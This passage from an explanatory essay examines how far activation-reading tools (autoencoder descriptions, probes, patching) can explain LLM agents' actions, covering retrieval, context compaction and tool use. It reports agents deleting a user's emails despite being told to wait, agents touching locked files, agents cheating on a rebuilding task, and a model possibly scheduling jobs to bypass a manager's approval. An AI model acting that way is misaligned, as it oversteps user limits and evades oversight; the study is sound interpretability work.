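That confirmation is necessary because most of the claims in these descriptions are unreliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. They had another language model split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names.

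The same descriptions were still informative. A model that saw only the description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders using the same method, the descriptions became more useful and less truthful as training went on.

The training rewards a description when the right activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can meet this test without being true. Similarly, a nickname can identify one person in an office even if it describes them badly.

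In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder to test how much the details affect the reconstruction. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when changed. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed many claims that should have mattered. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less well than the overall topic, so part of the problem may be that one vector, at one layer and position, doesn't hold the details in an easily readable form.

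Denamganaï tested how well an autoencoder's descriptions of activations help someone check a claim about a conversation. For 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote one true account of each conversation and several false ones that changed a detail or two. Another model then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. On a scale where 0% is its result with mismatched descriptions and 100% is a perfect result, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript instead, it scored 92% to 100%. Descriptions from an activation oracle or the logit lens were not much better than the autoencoder's.

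The transcript's better result isn't surprising, since the accounts were about what it contained. So Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript couldn't settle. Running the model again without the hint provided the correct label. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the autoencoders lost it when translating the activations into words, and their descriptions never mentioned the hint.

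For now, a natural language autoencoder is best used as a source of leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, and they look for independent confirmation. Used this way, the tool helped an automated auditor in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without access to the training data, the auditor found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. The tool also takes a lot of computation to use on agents, because each activation needs a description hundreds of tokens long. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and a long agent run can be many times that.

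### Where a text came from

The manager who has to approve Wednesday's payment wants to know where the recommendation of Supplier B came from. It would help if activations encoded whether a piece of text came from the user, a tool or the model itself. None of the experiments above was designed to test this, but a few are relevant.

The task-drift detector relies on the surrounding software to mark where the user's request ends and the document begins. The classifier then detects new instructions after that point, not whether the text came from an outsider. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat any such instruction as unauthorized because of where it appeared. They also found that the signal dropped sharply when the prompt described the document as an old chat session that the model should ignore. The activations therefore reflect how the context describes a text as well as the text itself.

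When researchers put words into Claude's reply that went against its preferences, the Jacobian lens showed the word "BUT". The model seems to have registered a conflict with the text presented as its own. This doesn't show that it recognized someone else had written the text, because a model might react the same way to a sentence it had produced and then found fault with.

Even a perfect reading of how the model classifies a text would not answer the manager's question. The agent wrote the supplier note on Monday. If Wednesday's activations represent the note as a tool result, they are accurate about how it arrived but don't show who wrote it. The network gets information about sources as more text, such as role markers and file names, and has no other way to check them.

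The same limit applies to the probes for tool use. Sun and Kazakov's chains of calls come closest to a record of where information came from, but their probe needs a vector from each of two calls in the same run, and Wednesday's recording has no vector for Monday's email. An error probe like Yeats and colleagues' compares a call with the request and the tool's definition, so it would count an order for Supplier B that follows the note as correct even if the email behind the note was forged.

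In the arithmetic case, Claude Opus 4.6 could register that 492 was wrong because the whole problem was in its context and it could do the sum itself. The purchasing agent can't check Tuesday's "B" this way without the price quotes, so its activations would show no conflict even if the script had made a mistake.

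## Information that can be decoded and information the model acts on

Sun and Kazakov's probe could tell which tool result fed which call, but when they patched the activations at the earlier call, the agent's next call stayed the same. Whether those activations "captured" the link depends on what the word means. It can mean at least four things:

- Information is *present* if the activations determine it, so that someone with unlimited computing power could work it out from them.
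- It is *decodable* if a known method can extract it from them.
- It is *used* if changing it inside the network would change what the model does.
- It is *traceable* if someone can follow it back to its source.

In the supplier example, Wednesday's activations determine how the model interpreted the note "Supplier B is preferred", perhaps as a standing instruction or as somebody's opinion. If nobody has a probe that separates the two, the interpretation is present but not decodable. Suppose a probe can detect that the note gives no reason for the preference. If the agent would have placed the same order after reading a note with a reason, the missing reason is decodable but not used. The supplier's name is used if patching in activations from a run with "Supplier A" changes the order. The name still isn't traceable to its source from the recording, because a genuine email and a forged one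 could have produced the same note.

The theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues proved guarantees only that information in the context is present in the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the theorem means there is one correct text to recover, but that computing it efficiently is hard. What can be decoded also depends on the method. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an activation oracle can put into words.

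A model can also use information that probes can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors changed the predicted count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the vectors at the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

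### What a probe's accuracy can establish

Because a probe is itself trained, it may learn to solve a problem that the network never solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. To check a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

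$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

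Control tasks have to suit the material. In a chain of reasoning, for example, a probe might succeed by detecting a state's position in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore gives all states at the same position one random label, and also shuffles the real labels among them. Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that turns the language model itself into the probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

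Another check is to train a simple classifier on the text, often using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats such baselines. Many probes beat them narrowly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe at detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma-3-12B.

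A probe can pass all these checks and still decode information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some models on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, and others on tasks that didn't. It found that probes recovered the property about equally well from both groups.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses information contained in its activations by removing that information and checking whether its word predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

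Removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions only cut it to 89.7%. A probe could find where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information left word prediction at 94%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property on word prediction.

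Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which features the probe weighted most and which ones the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 9%. The features only the probe relied on do seem to affect the answer somewhat, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter most.

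### An agent that has to keep track of locks

In these experiments, the facts stay fixed while the model answers, but an agent's surroundings change as it works. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies this with a small file system containing three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked.

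The opening message gives each file's lock state. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file, and a message names the file but doesn't give its new state. If `beta.log` starts out locked, one toggle unlocks it and a second locks it again. The agent can use one of its eight turns to check a file, but it doesn't need to, because the full history stays in its context. A short program that replays this history gets every lock state right. The activations therefore contain the current lock states, even when no sentence in the context states them.

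Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can either reason before each command or give the command directly. They measured the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. Without reasoning, the rate was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, it was 1.4–2.3% and 3.4–4.8%, respectively. Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents didn't lower the rate by avoiding the task.

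The ranges come from three versions of the experiment, which kept all, some or none of the agent's earlier reasoning in its context. For Qwen3-8B, keeping all of it instead of none lowered the violation rate by only half a percentage point, while reasoning afresh at each step lowered it by about 21 points. This fits the theory that writing out reasoning gives a model extra computation. In episodes twice as long, keeping the reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

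Earlier reasoning can also mislead the agent. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and compared what it did with and without a new toggle that locked the file. When the model didn't reason again, the toggle had little effect: it moved the file in 36 cases without the toggle and 31 with it. When it did reason again, the toggle cut the moves from 52 to 21. Those 21 mistakes all involved files with an earlier toggle, which the model may have confused with the new one. In a rerun, labeling each announcement with when it happened cut these mistakes from 26 to 13. Notes saved between sessions can go out of date in the same way.

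### What the model reports and what it does

Asking the agent is one way to find out which files it takes to be locked. Mouseli and Moayedi added a question, such as whether `beta.log` is currently locked, and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.99 for files that had not been toggled since the history last stated whether they were locked. For files toggled an odd number of times since then, the AUROC was 0.28, which is worse than guessing, so the model tended to report the outdated value. When the model reasoned before answering, the AUROC for these files rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on them with or without reasoning.

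Probes didn't do much better than reading the text:

| Method for finding Qwen3-8B's locks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.49 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the text | 0.77 |
| Repeating the last value the text stated | 0.76 |
| Replaying the history | 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on locked files and the accuracy on unlocked ones. The comparison with shuffled labels suggests the probe works, but the comparison with text baselines suggests it mostly recovers what the text last stated. When Mouseli and Moayedi retrained the probes and tested them on files with outdated values, the probes' average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.61, depending on the layer. The current lock was present in these cases but barely decodable.

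Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and in 106 of them the text had last described the file as locked, with no toggle since. Losing track of the toggles therefore doesn't explain most of these unsafe commands. The model's answers about the lock are nearly perfect in cases like these, so most of the violations happened where the relevant fact was easy to decode.

Giving the model the facts didn't solve the problem either. Mouseli and Moayedi inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location right before the command in 400 saved histories. For Qwen3-8B, the table lowered the violation rate from 49% of attempts to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. But the table also led the model to check less and move more, so the total number of violations rose from 21 to 32. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length left the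 rate at 47%, so the benefit depends on the reasoning's content.

They then swapped the reasoning between histories. For Qwen3-8B, they built 114 pairs of histories, identical except for whether one file started out locked, and had the model reason about each. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, the model never moved the locked file. With the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. The swap had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B when the history included a toggle, but it changed little for Qwen3.5-9B in that case.

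The agent's commands seem to follow the plan in its reasoning more than the individual statements there. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in the reasoning's description of the file, the agent changed its decision about whether to move the file in only one pair. One edited passage listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still ended with an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone.

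### Where the answer and the action get their information

Activation patching helps explain how a model can answer correctly and act wrongly. Mouseli and Moayedi took the same history and ended it with either the question about the lock or the prompt for a command. They ran the model on the unlocked version and copied in activations from the locked version, at one layer and one group of positions at a time. Let $x_U$ and $x_L$ be the output they measured on the unlocked and locked versions, and $x_P$ the output after the patch. The patch then recovers this fraction of the difference between the versions:

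$$R = \frac{x_P - x_U}{x_L - x_U}.$$

For the question, $x$ compares the log-probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked". For the command, it is the log-probability of moving the file. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the lock in the text.

In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, the model's answer to a question about a lock depended mostly on activations at the question's tokens, which recovered up to 0.72 of the difference. The command depended more on activations spread over the history after the token that stated the lock. These recovered up to 0.57 for the command but at most 0.19 for the answer. The pattern was the same when both outputs followed an outdated value. Asking about a lock therefore causes the model to gather the information at the question's tokens, and the command doesn't depend on the information gathered there.

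An accurate probe can miss even the information the model uses to answer. One probe, trained at the last token of the question, decoded whether a file was locked with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the later layers, but patching only the direction it used recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the model's answer. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for locked and unlocked files, was slightly less accurate as a probe but recovered most of the effect. Neither direction had much influence on the command. Mouseli and Moayedi also added probe directions to the activations in 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe. None changed the answer about one file without also shifting the answers about the others.

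The study is limited by its tiny environment and its two main models, which are both small and come from the same developer. Mouseli and Moayedi found that reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but they did the patching only on the two main models, and only with reasoning turned off. Agents that reason before acting may show a smaller gap between what their activations contain and what they do. The full history also stayed in the context, which often isn't true of agents on long tasks.

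Other experiments suggest that the gap isn't limited to very small models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models with 20 to 70 billion parameters play repeated games against an opponent whose strategy they had to infer. A probe could estimate that strategy from the activations just before each move. In about 95% of games, playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. A linear predictor trained on the raw game history estimated the strategy nearly as well, so the probe may have done part of the inference itself. But the models also often failed to play the best response to the strategy they reported when asked, and that comparison doesn't need a probe.

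### Would better methods close the gap?

A defender of premise 4 could reply that linear probes are crude and better tools will reveal more. Mouseli and Moayedi's results partly support this. At the last token, the directions for the answer had failed, but a direction computed from differences in the command itself recovered most of the effect on the command. An inspector who looks for what drives the action and tests it by intervention can learn more than one who chooses the most accurate probe.

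A more powerful reader, though, can succeed by doing the tracking itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps from a network's activations to a proposed algorithm can fit almost perfectly, even when the network can't do the task. In the file system, a powerful enough reader could recover the history from the activations, replay it and get every lock right, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done any tracking.

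A better reader also can't make a model use what it represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models with versions given post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In every model, probes could decode almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less accurate on average, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. So whether a model uses what can be decoded depends partly on its training.

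Letting the model reason may close much of the gap between the information that can be decoded and the information the model acts on. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognize that a task needs a tool and then call the tool. In the standard version of Qwen3-235B, recognizing the need without calling the tool was about 43 percentage points more common than calling it without recognizing the need. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2 points. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) instead changes the activations during a run so that the model's answer agrees with what a probe decodes. It reports higher accuracy, but the method alters the behavior an inspector wants to explain.

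Steering of this kind has been less successful in medicine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases and asked it to pick out the dangerous ones. A probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones. Their best steering method corrected 24% of the missed cases but made the model miss 6% of those it had correctly flagged.

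The true gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. A better program for reading the model's replies raised the 45% figure to 73%. The probe may also have partly detected who wrote the text, because a single physician had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The model wouldn't have to use the information for this to work, but the probe would have to work on cases where the writing style doesn't indicate whether the case is dangerous.

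## Outside state the model never reads or reads only in part

Under premise 1, external state affects what the model does only by entering its context. But software usually determines what enters, and what it leaves out can matter as much to the result as what it includes.

### Notes that a retriever leaves out

Suppose the purchasing agent has built up 10,000 notes, far too many for its context, and a retriever selects five for each request. Many retrievers use an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector. The retriever compares the request's vector $v(q)$ with the vector $v(n_i)$ of each note, usually by a score such as

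$$s_i = v(q)\cdot v(n_i),$$

and returns the five notes with the highest scores.

The agent receives a request to order 200 brake pads, along with the five highest-scoring notes. All five are about brake pads and favor Supplier B. The sixth-ranked note reads "Supplier B is under investigation for fraud. Make no payments." It scores slightly too low to be included because it doesn't mention brake pads. If it had ranked fifth, the agent would probably have held the order.

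An inspector with a full recording of the activations would find a model that read five favorable notes and drew a sensible conclusion. If someone deleted the fraud note and ran the agent again, the retriever would return the same five notes and the network would compute the same activations. The recording therefore can't show whether the fraud note existed. This is arguably consistent with premise 1, because the note had no effect on the model. But the ranking did have an effect, and the context contains only the five notes it selected, without the scores or the rejected notes.

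*MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, stored the statement that a woman named Amara sends her old teacher postcards only from her hometown, but the retriever returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". When asked whether Amara would write from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe", but the right answer was no.

Models aren't good at noticing such gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect what someone had removed from a text. The models of the time did poorly, probably because missing text has no keys for attention to find. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, points out that placeholders can't help find omissions, because you have to know where a gap is to mark it.

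Better training may not fix the retriever either. There are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose five notes from 10,000. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of entries in the vectors limits how many of these sets the retriever can return, whatever the request. They built a simple test around this limit, and leading embedding models failed it. The limit applies to retrievers that use one vector per text, so an agent that searches by keyword avoids it.

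How often errors come from a note the model never received depends on the test. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), in which agents must fill in tool arguments from memory, found that retrieval misses were the largest category of error even for strong memory systems. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of errors across three memory systems happened after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Activations could help explain why a model misused a note it received, but to explain why a note was missed, an inspector needs the retriever's scores and a copy of the notes as they were at the time.

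### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction replaces text that the model has already read with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that scaffolds usually trigger compaction when the context reaches 90–95% of the window. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer can request a summary at any point or set a token threshold that triggers one.

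In early 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that her large inbox triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". She had also tried to remove instructions telling the agent to be proactive and may have missed some, so compaction might not fully explain the deletions.

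Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this incident into an experiment. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, they sent it a scripted message to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

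When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Activations could help explain those deletions, because the instruction was in the context. In the 28 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, a recording that starts after compaction would show only a model continuing the task described in the summary. An inspector would learn more from the call that produced the summary, when the instruction was still in the context. A probe might show whether the model represented the instruction as still in force while leaving it out of the summary.

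Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into long histories from chats, tool use and web research. On average, the summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of the instructions. Retention was about 90% for some histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories got longer. A separate program that extracted the user's constraints and attached them to the summary raised retention above 90%.

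Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

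Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions dropped 19% of the users' constraints. This is much less than Wang and colleagues report, perhaps because the models were stronger and many of the constraints described the product itself. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements about what to build from its own files, while a rule such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

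A dropped rule doesn't always explain later misbehavior. In the program-rebuilding test, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context.

### Inputs kept in a programming environment

A scaffold can also keep the full text outside the context and let the model look things up in it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary, but this didn't improve task scores.

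Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the text outside from the start. A recursive language model is a scaffold around an ordinary model, and it works as follows:

1. The scaffold opens a Python session and stores the entire prompt in a variable.
2. It gives the main model, called the root, only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening characters.
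3. The root writes code to search or split the prompt. The code can also call a language model on any piece of it.
4. The scaffold runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It adds only a shortened version of any printed output to the root's history.
5. The root writes more code, and the cycle continues until it marks a variable or a piece of text as the final answer.

If $h_t$ is the root's history after $t$ rounds and $\|$ means joining texts, then

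$$h_{t+1} = h_t \,\|\, \text{code}_t \,\|\, \mathrm{short}(\text{output}_t).$$

The prompt never appears in this history, except for the parts that the code prints.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. One task was to answer questions from 1,000 documents, which together run to 6–11 million tokens. GPT-5's window holds 272,000. Another was to list all pairs of users in a dataset who met some condition, which requires checking nearly every entry against every other. The scores are out of 100:

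| Method | 1,000 documents | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls on pieces | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, calls on pieces | 91.3 | 58.0 |

Most of the gain on the document questions comes from keeping the text outside the context, since an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did just as well. The calls on pieces of the text helped more with the pairs.

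One run shows how little of an input the network may read. The question was who won a beauty pageant at a town festival, and the documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code that searched them for keywords, including the names of Filipino dishes that the question hadn't mentioned. The search turned up a promising passage in one document. A call on that document found the winner's name, and two more calls confirmed it.

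GPT-5's activations could help explain why it chose those keywords. But string matching searched the 1,000 documents, and GPT-5 never processed most of their text. As with the fraud note, the recordings would look the same whether or not another document contained a correction that used none of the keywords.

The root model may not read the full answer either. In a run on the pairs task, code assembled 10,731 pairs into the final answer and printed only the count and the first five pairs. An inspector would need the Python variables to know what the system answered, and GPT-5-mini's activations to study how it classified the entries.

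Later work has questioned how much the recursion contributes. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, found that GPT-5 did better without recursive calls on pieces of the input in two of three tests. For inputs that fit in the context window, recursion often did worse than giving the model the whole text. Their alternative runs eight candidate programs and selects one using agreement between answers, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. It beat the original method by up to 22 points, but it adds another selection step outside the network.

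Letting the called models make further calls has had mixed results. It raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task to 76.0 but lowered several scores for Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, deeper recursion reduced accuracy. In one run, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the prompt but instead gave facts about atomic nuclei from its training.

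Developers are nevertheless starting to train models for this way of working. Prime Intellect, an AI company, calls it a major focus of its research. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalizes a version in which a call pauses the current context, starts a new one with its own prompt, and returns only the answer to the paused context. An inspector who records only the paused context therefore gets the answer without the text or the reasoning behind it.

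### Effects after the model has stopped

Some external state affects the world without ever returning to the model. Suppose that on Monday the purchasing agent creates a scheduled job to order brake pads every Friday from whichever supplier a settings file names. The session ends, and on Friday the operating system runs the job. In the notation of the agent loop, the environment changes with no action from the model:

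$$\mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, \varnothing).$$

The company has bought parts on a day when the model ran no forward passes. A changed permission can also have a delayed effect. If the agent gives a contractor write access to a folder, the contractor can use it a month later.

The scaffold's code can also determine what happens. It might pay any invoice under $500 automatically and send larger ones to the manager. The model produces the same request in either case and may never receive the rule. Claude Code has hooks, scripts that the scaffold runs automatically at certain points in a session, and Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows when they run.

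If "does" includes consequences, these cases make premise 1 false. A defender can reply that if the agent created the job, its decision to do so passed through its activations, so the inspector should look at Monday's recording instead of Friday's.

This is a good reply when the model wrote the job and understood it. Monday's activations may show whether the model represented the job as continuing after the session, or whether it chose the job to get around the manager's approval. That covers an important safety concern, because a model that deliberately sets up something harmful for later must produce the commands in forward passes that an inspector could record.

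The reply is weaker when the model misunderstood what it wrote. In the standard scheduling format, `0 9 * * 5` runs a job once, at 9:00 on Fridays, but `* 9 * * 5` runs it every minute from 9:00 to 9:59 on Fridays. If the agent wrote the second line by mistake, its activations might accurately show that it expected one order a week. The company would get 60 a week, and reading the schedule line would be the quickest way to find out why.

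If someone else wrote the code, the model's activations may contain no decision to find. A developer wrote the $500 rule, and an installer that the agent ran without reading might have added its own job. The same problem arises in compaction. One method that Salle and colleagues tested deletes old tool results by a fixed rule, without calling any model, so there are no activations to inspect. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries for other models. With those summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. If Haiku leaves out an instruction and GPT-5.4 then violates it, an inspector could look for the reason for the omission in Haiku's activations but not in GPT-5.4's.

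The reply also fails when the world changes later. Suppose the model wrote the Friday job correctly on Monday, when the settings file named Supplier B. On Thursday, an employee changes the file to Supplier C, and on Friday the job orders from C. Monday's activations might show whether the model considered that the file could change, but they can't show Thursday's edit. To find out why the company bought from Supplier C, the manager needs the job's code and the file's edit history.

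## Computation handed to code interpreters and other tools

The Friday job bought parts while no model was running. Tuesday's script in the supplier example is a more ordinary case. The model ran before and after the script, but the script compared the 10,000 quotes and returned only the letter "B".

### From word problems to scripts

Early language models often got arithmetic wrong, even when they had set up a problem correctly. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) therefore had OpenAI's Codex model translate each word problem into a short Python program, which a Python interpreter then ran. To find how much Olivia has left from 23 dollars after buying five bagels at 3 dollars each, Codex writes one line that multiplies `bagels` by `bagel_cost` and another that subtracts the result from `money_initial`, and the interpreter does the arithmetic.

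On a set of grade-school word problems, this method solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when Codex reasoned in text. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to about 23% with reasoning in text and to about 61% with the interpreter. When they had Codex write the program and predict its output without an interpreter, it solved 23.2% of the original problems, so most of the benefit came from running the code.

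*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) trained a model to decide which tools to call, when to call them and what to send them. The tools included a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

Agents now routinely hand computation to tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that, for a tool defined by the developer, the model receives a description of the inputs and, later, the result, but never the tool's code.

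Newer scaffolds let the model write one script that calls many tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. If the model requests each person's expenses separately, more than 2,000 expense lines enter its context, and the model has to add them up itself. If it writes a script instead, the script fetches the expenses, adds them up, compares the totals with the limits and prints two or three names. This reduces the data entering the context from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

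Data can also move between tools without entering the model's context. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a script copies customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database, and the model never receives them. *Good to Go* (2026) records an agent's tool calls the first time the agent does a recurring task and turns them into a fixed program that does later runs without the model.

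### How much agents depend on their tools

The effect of taking tools away varies a lot. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25 tasks each. Both completed 9 with a tool set for searching monitoring data and logs. Without it, they completed 6 and 5, respectively. Two other tool sets made almost no difference.

*LEGION* (2026) tested agents that investigate security incidents. It removed tools that do some of the detection, such as one that lists risky users, but still let the agents query the data. Their results barely changed, apart from a small drop in how much of the evidence they found. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) banned an image-analysis agent from zooming in on pictures in training and testing. Its accuracy was 58.1%, only 1.1 points below that of an agent that was allowed to zoom but had largely stopped doing so by the end of training. Sun and colleagues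 used their probe to discourage unneeded calls on a web-search test, which removed up to 56% of the calls without reducing accuracy.

Offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking hard mathematics problems. It solved 66.0% without a Python tool and 58.0% with one available, although it almost never used the tool.

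These figures measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to where a computation took place. A model that could add up 2,000 expense lines correctly by itself would be just as accurate without the script. But when it uses the script, the interpreter does the adding, and the model's activations contain none of the intermediate sums. An inspector therefore has to check whether the model used the script in that particular run.

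### Two scripts that print the same letter

Suppose the purchasing agent calls a tool named `rank_suppliers` on the file of quotes and gets back "B". In one version of the company, the tool runs a script that adds up each supplier's prices and prints the name of the cheapest. In another version, the script ignores the prices and prints the top name on a fixed list. Supplier B is both the cheapest and the top name on the list, so both scripts print "B".

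The manager would want to know which script ran, but the activations from the pass that follows the result can't show it:

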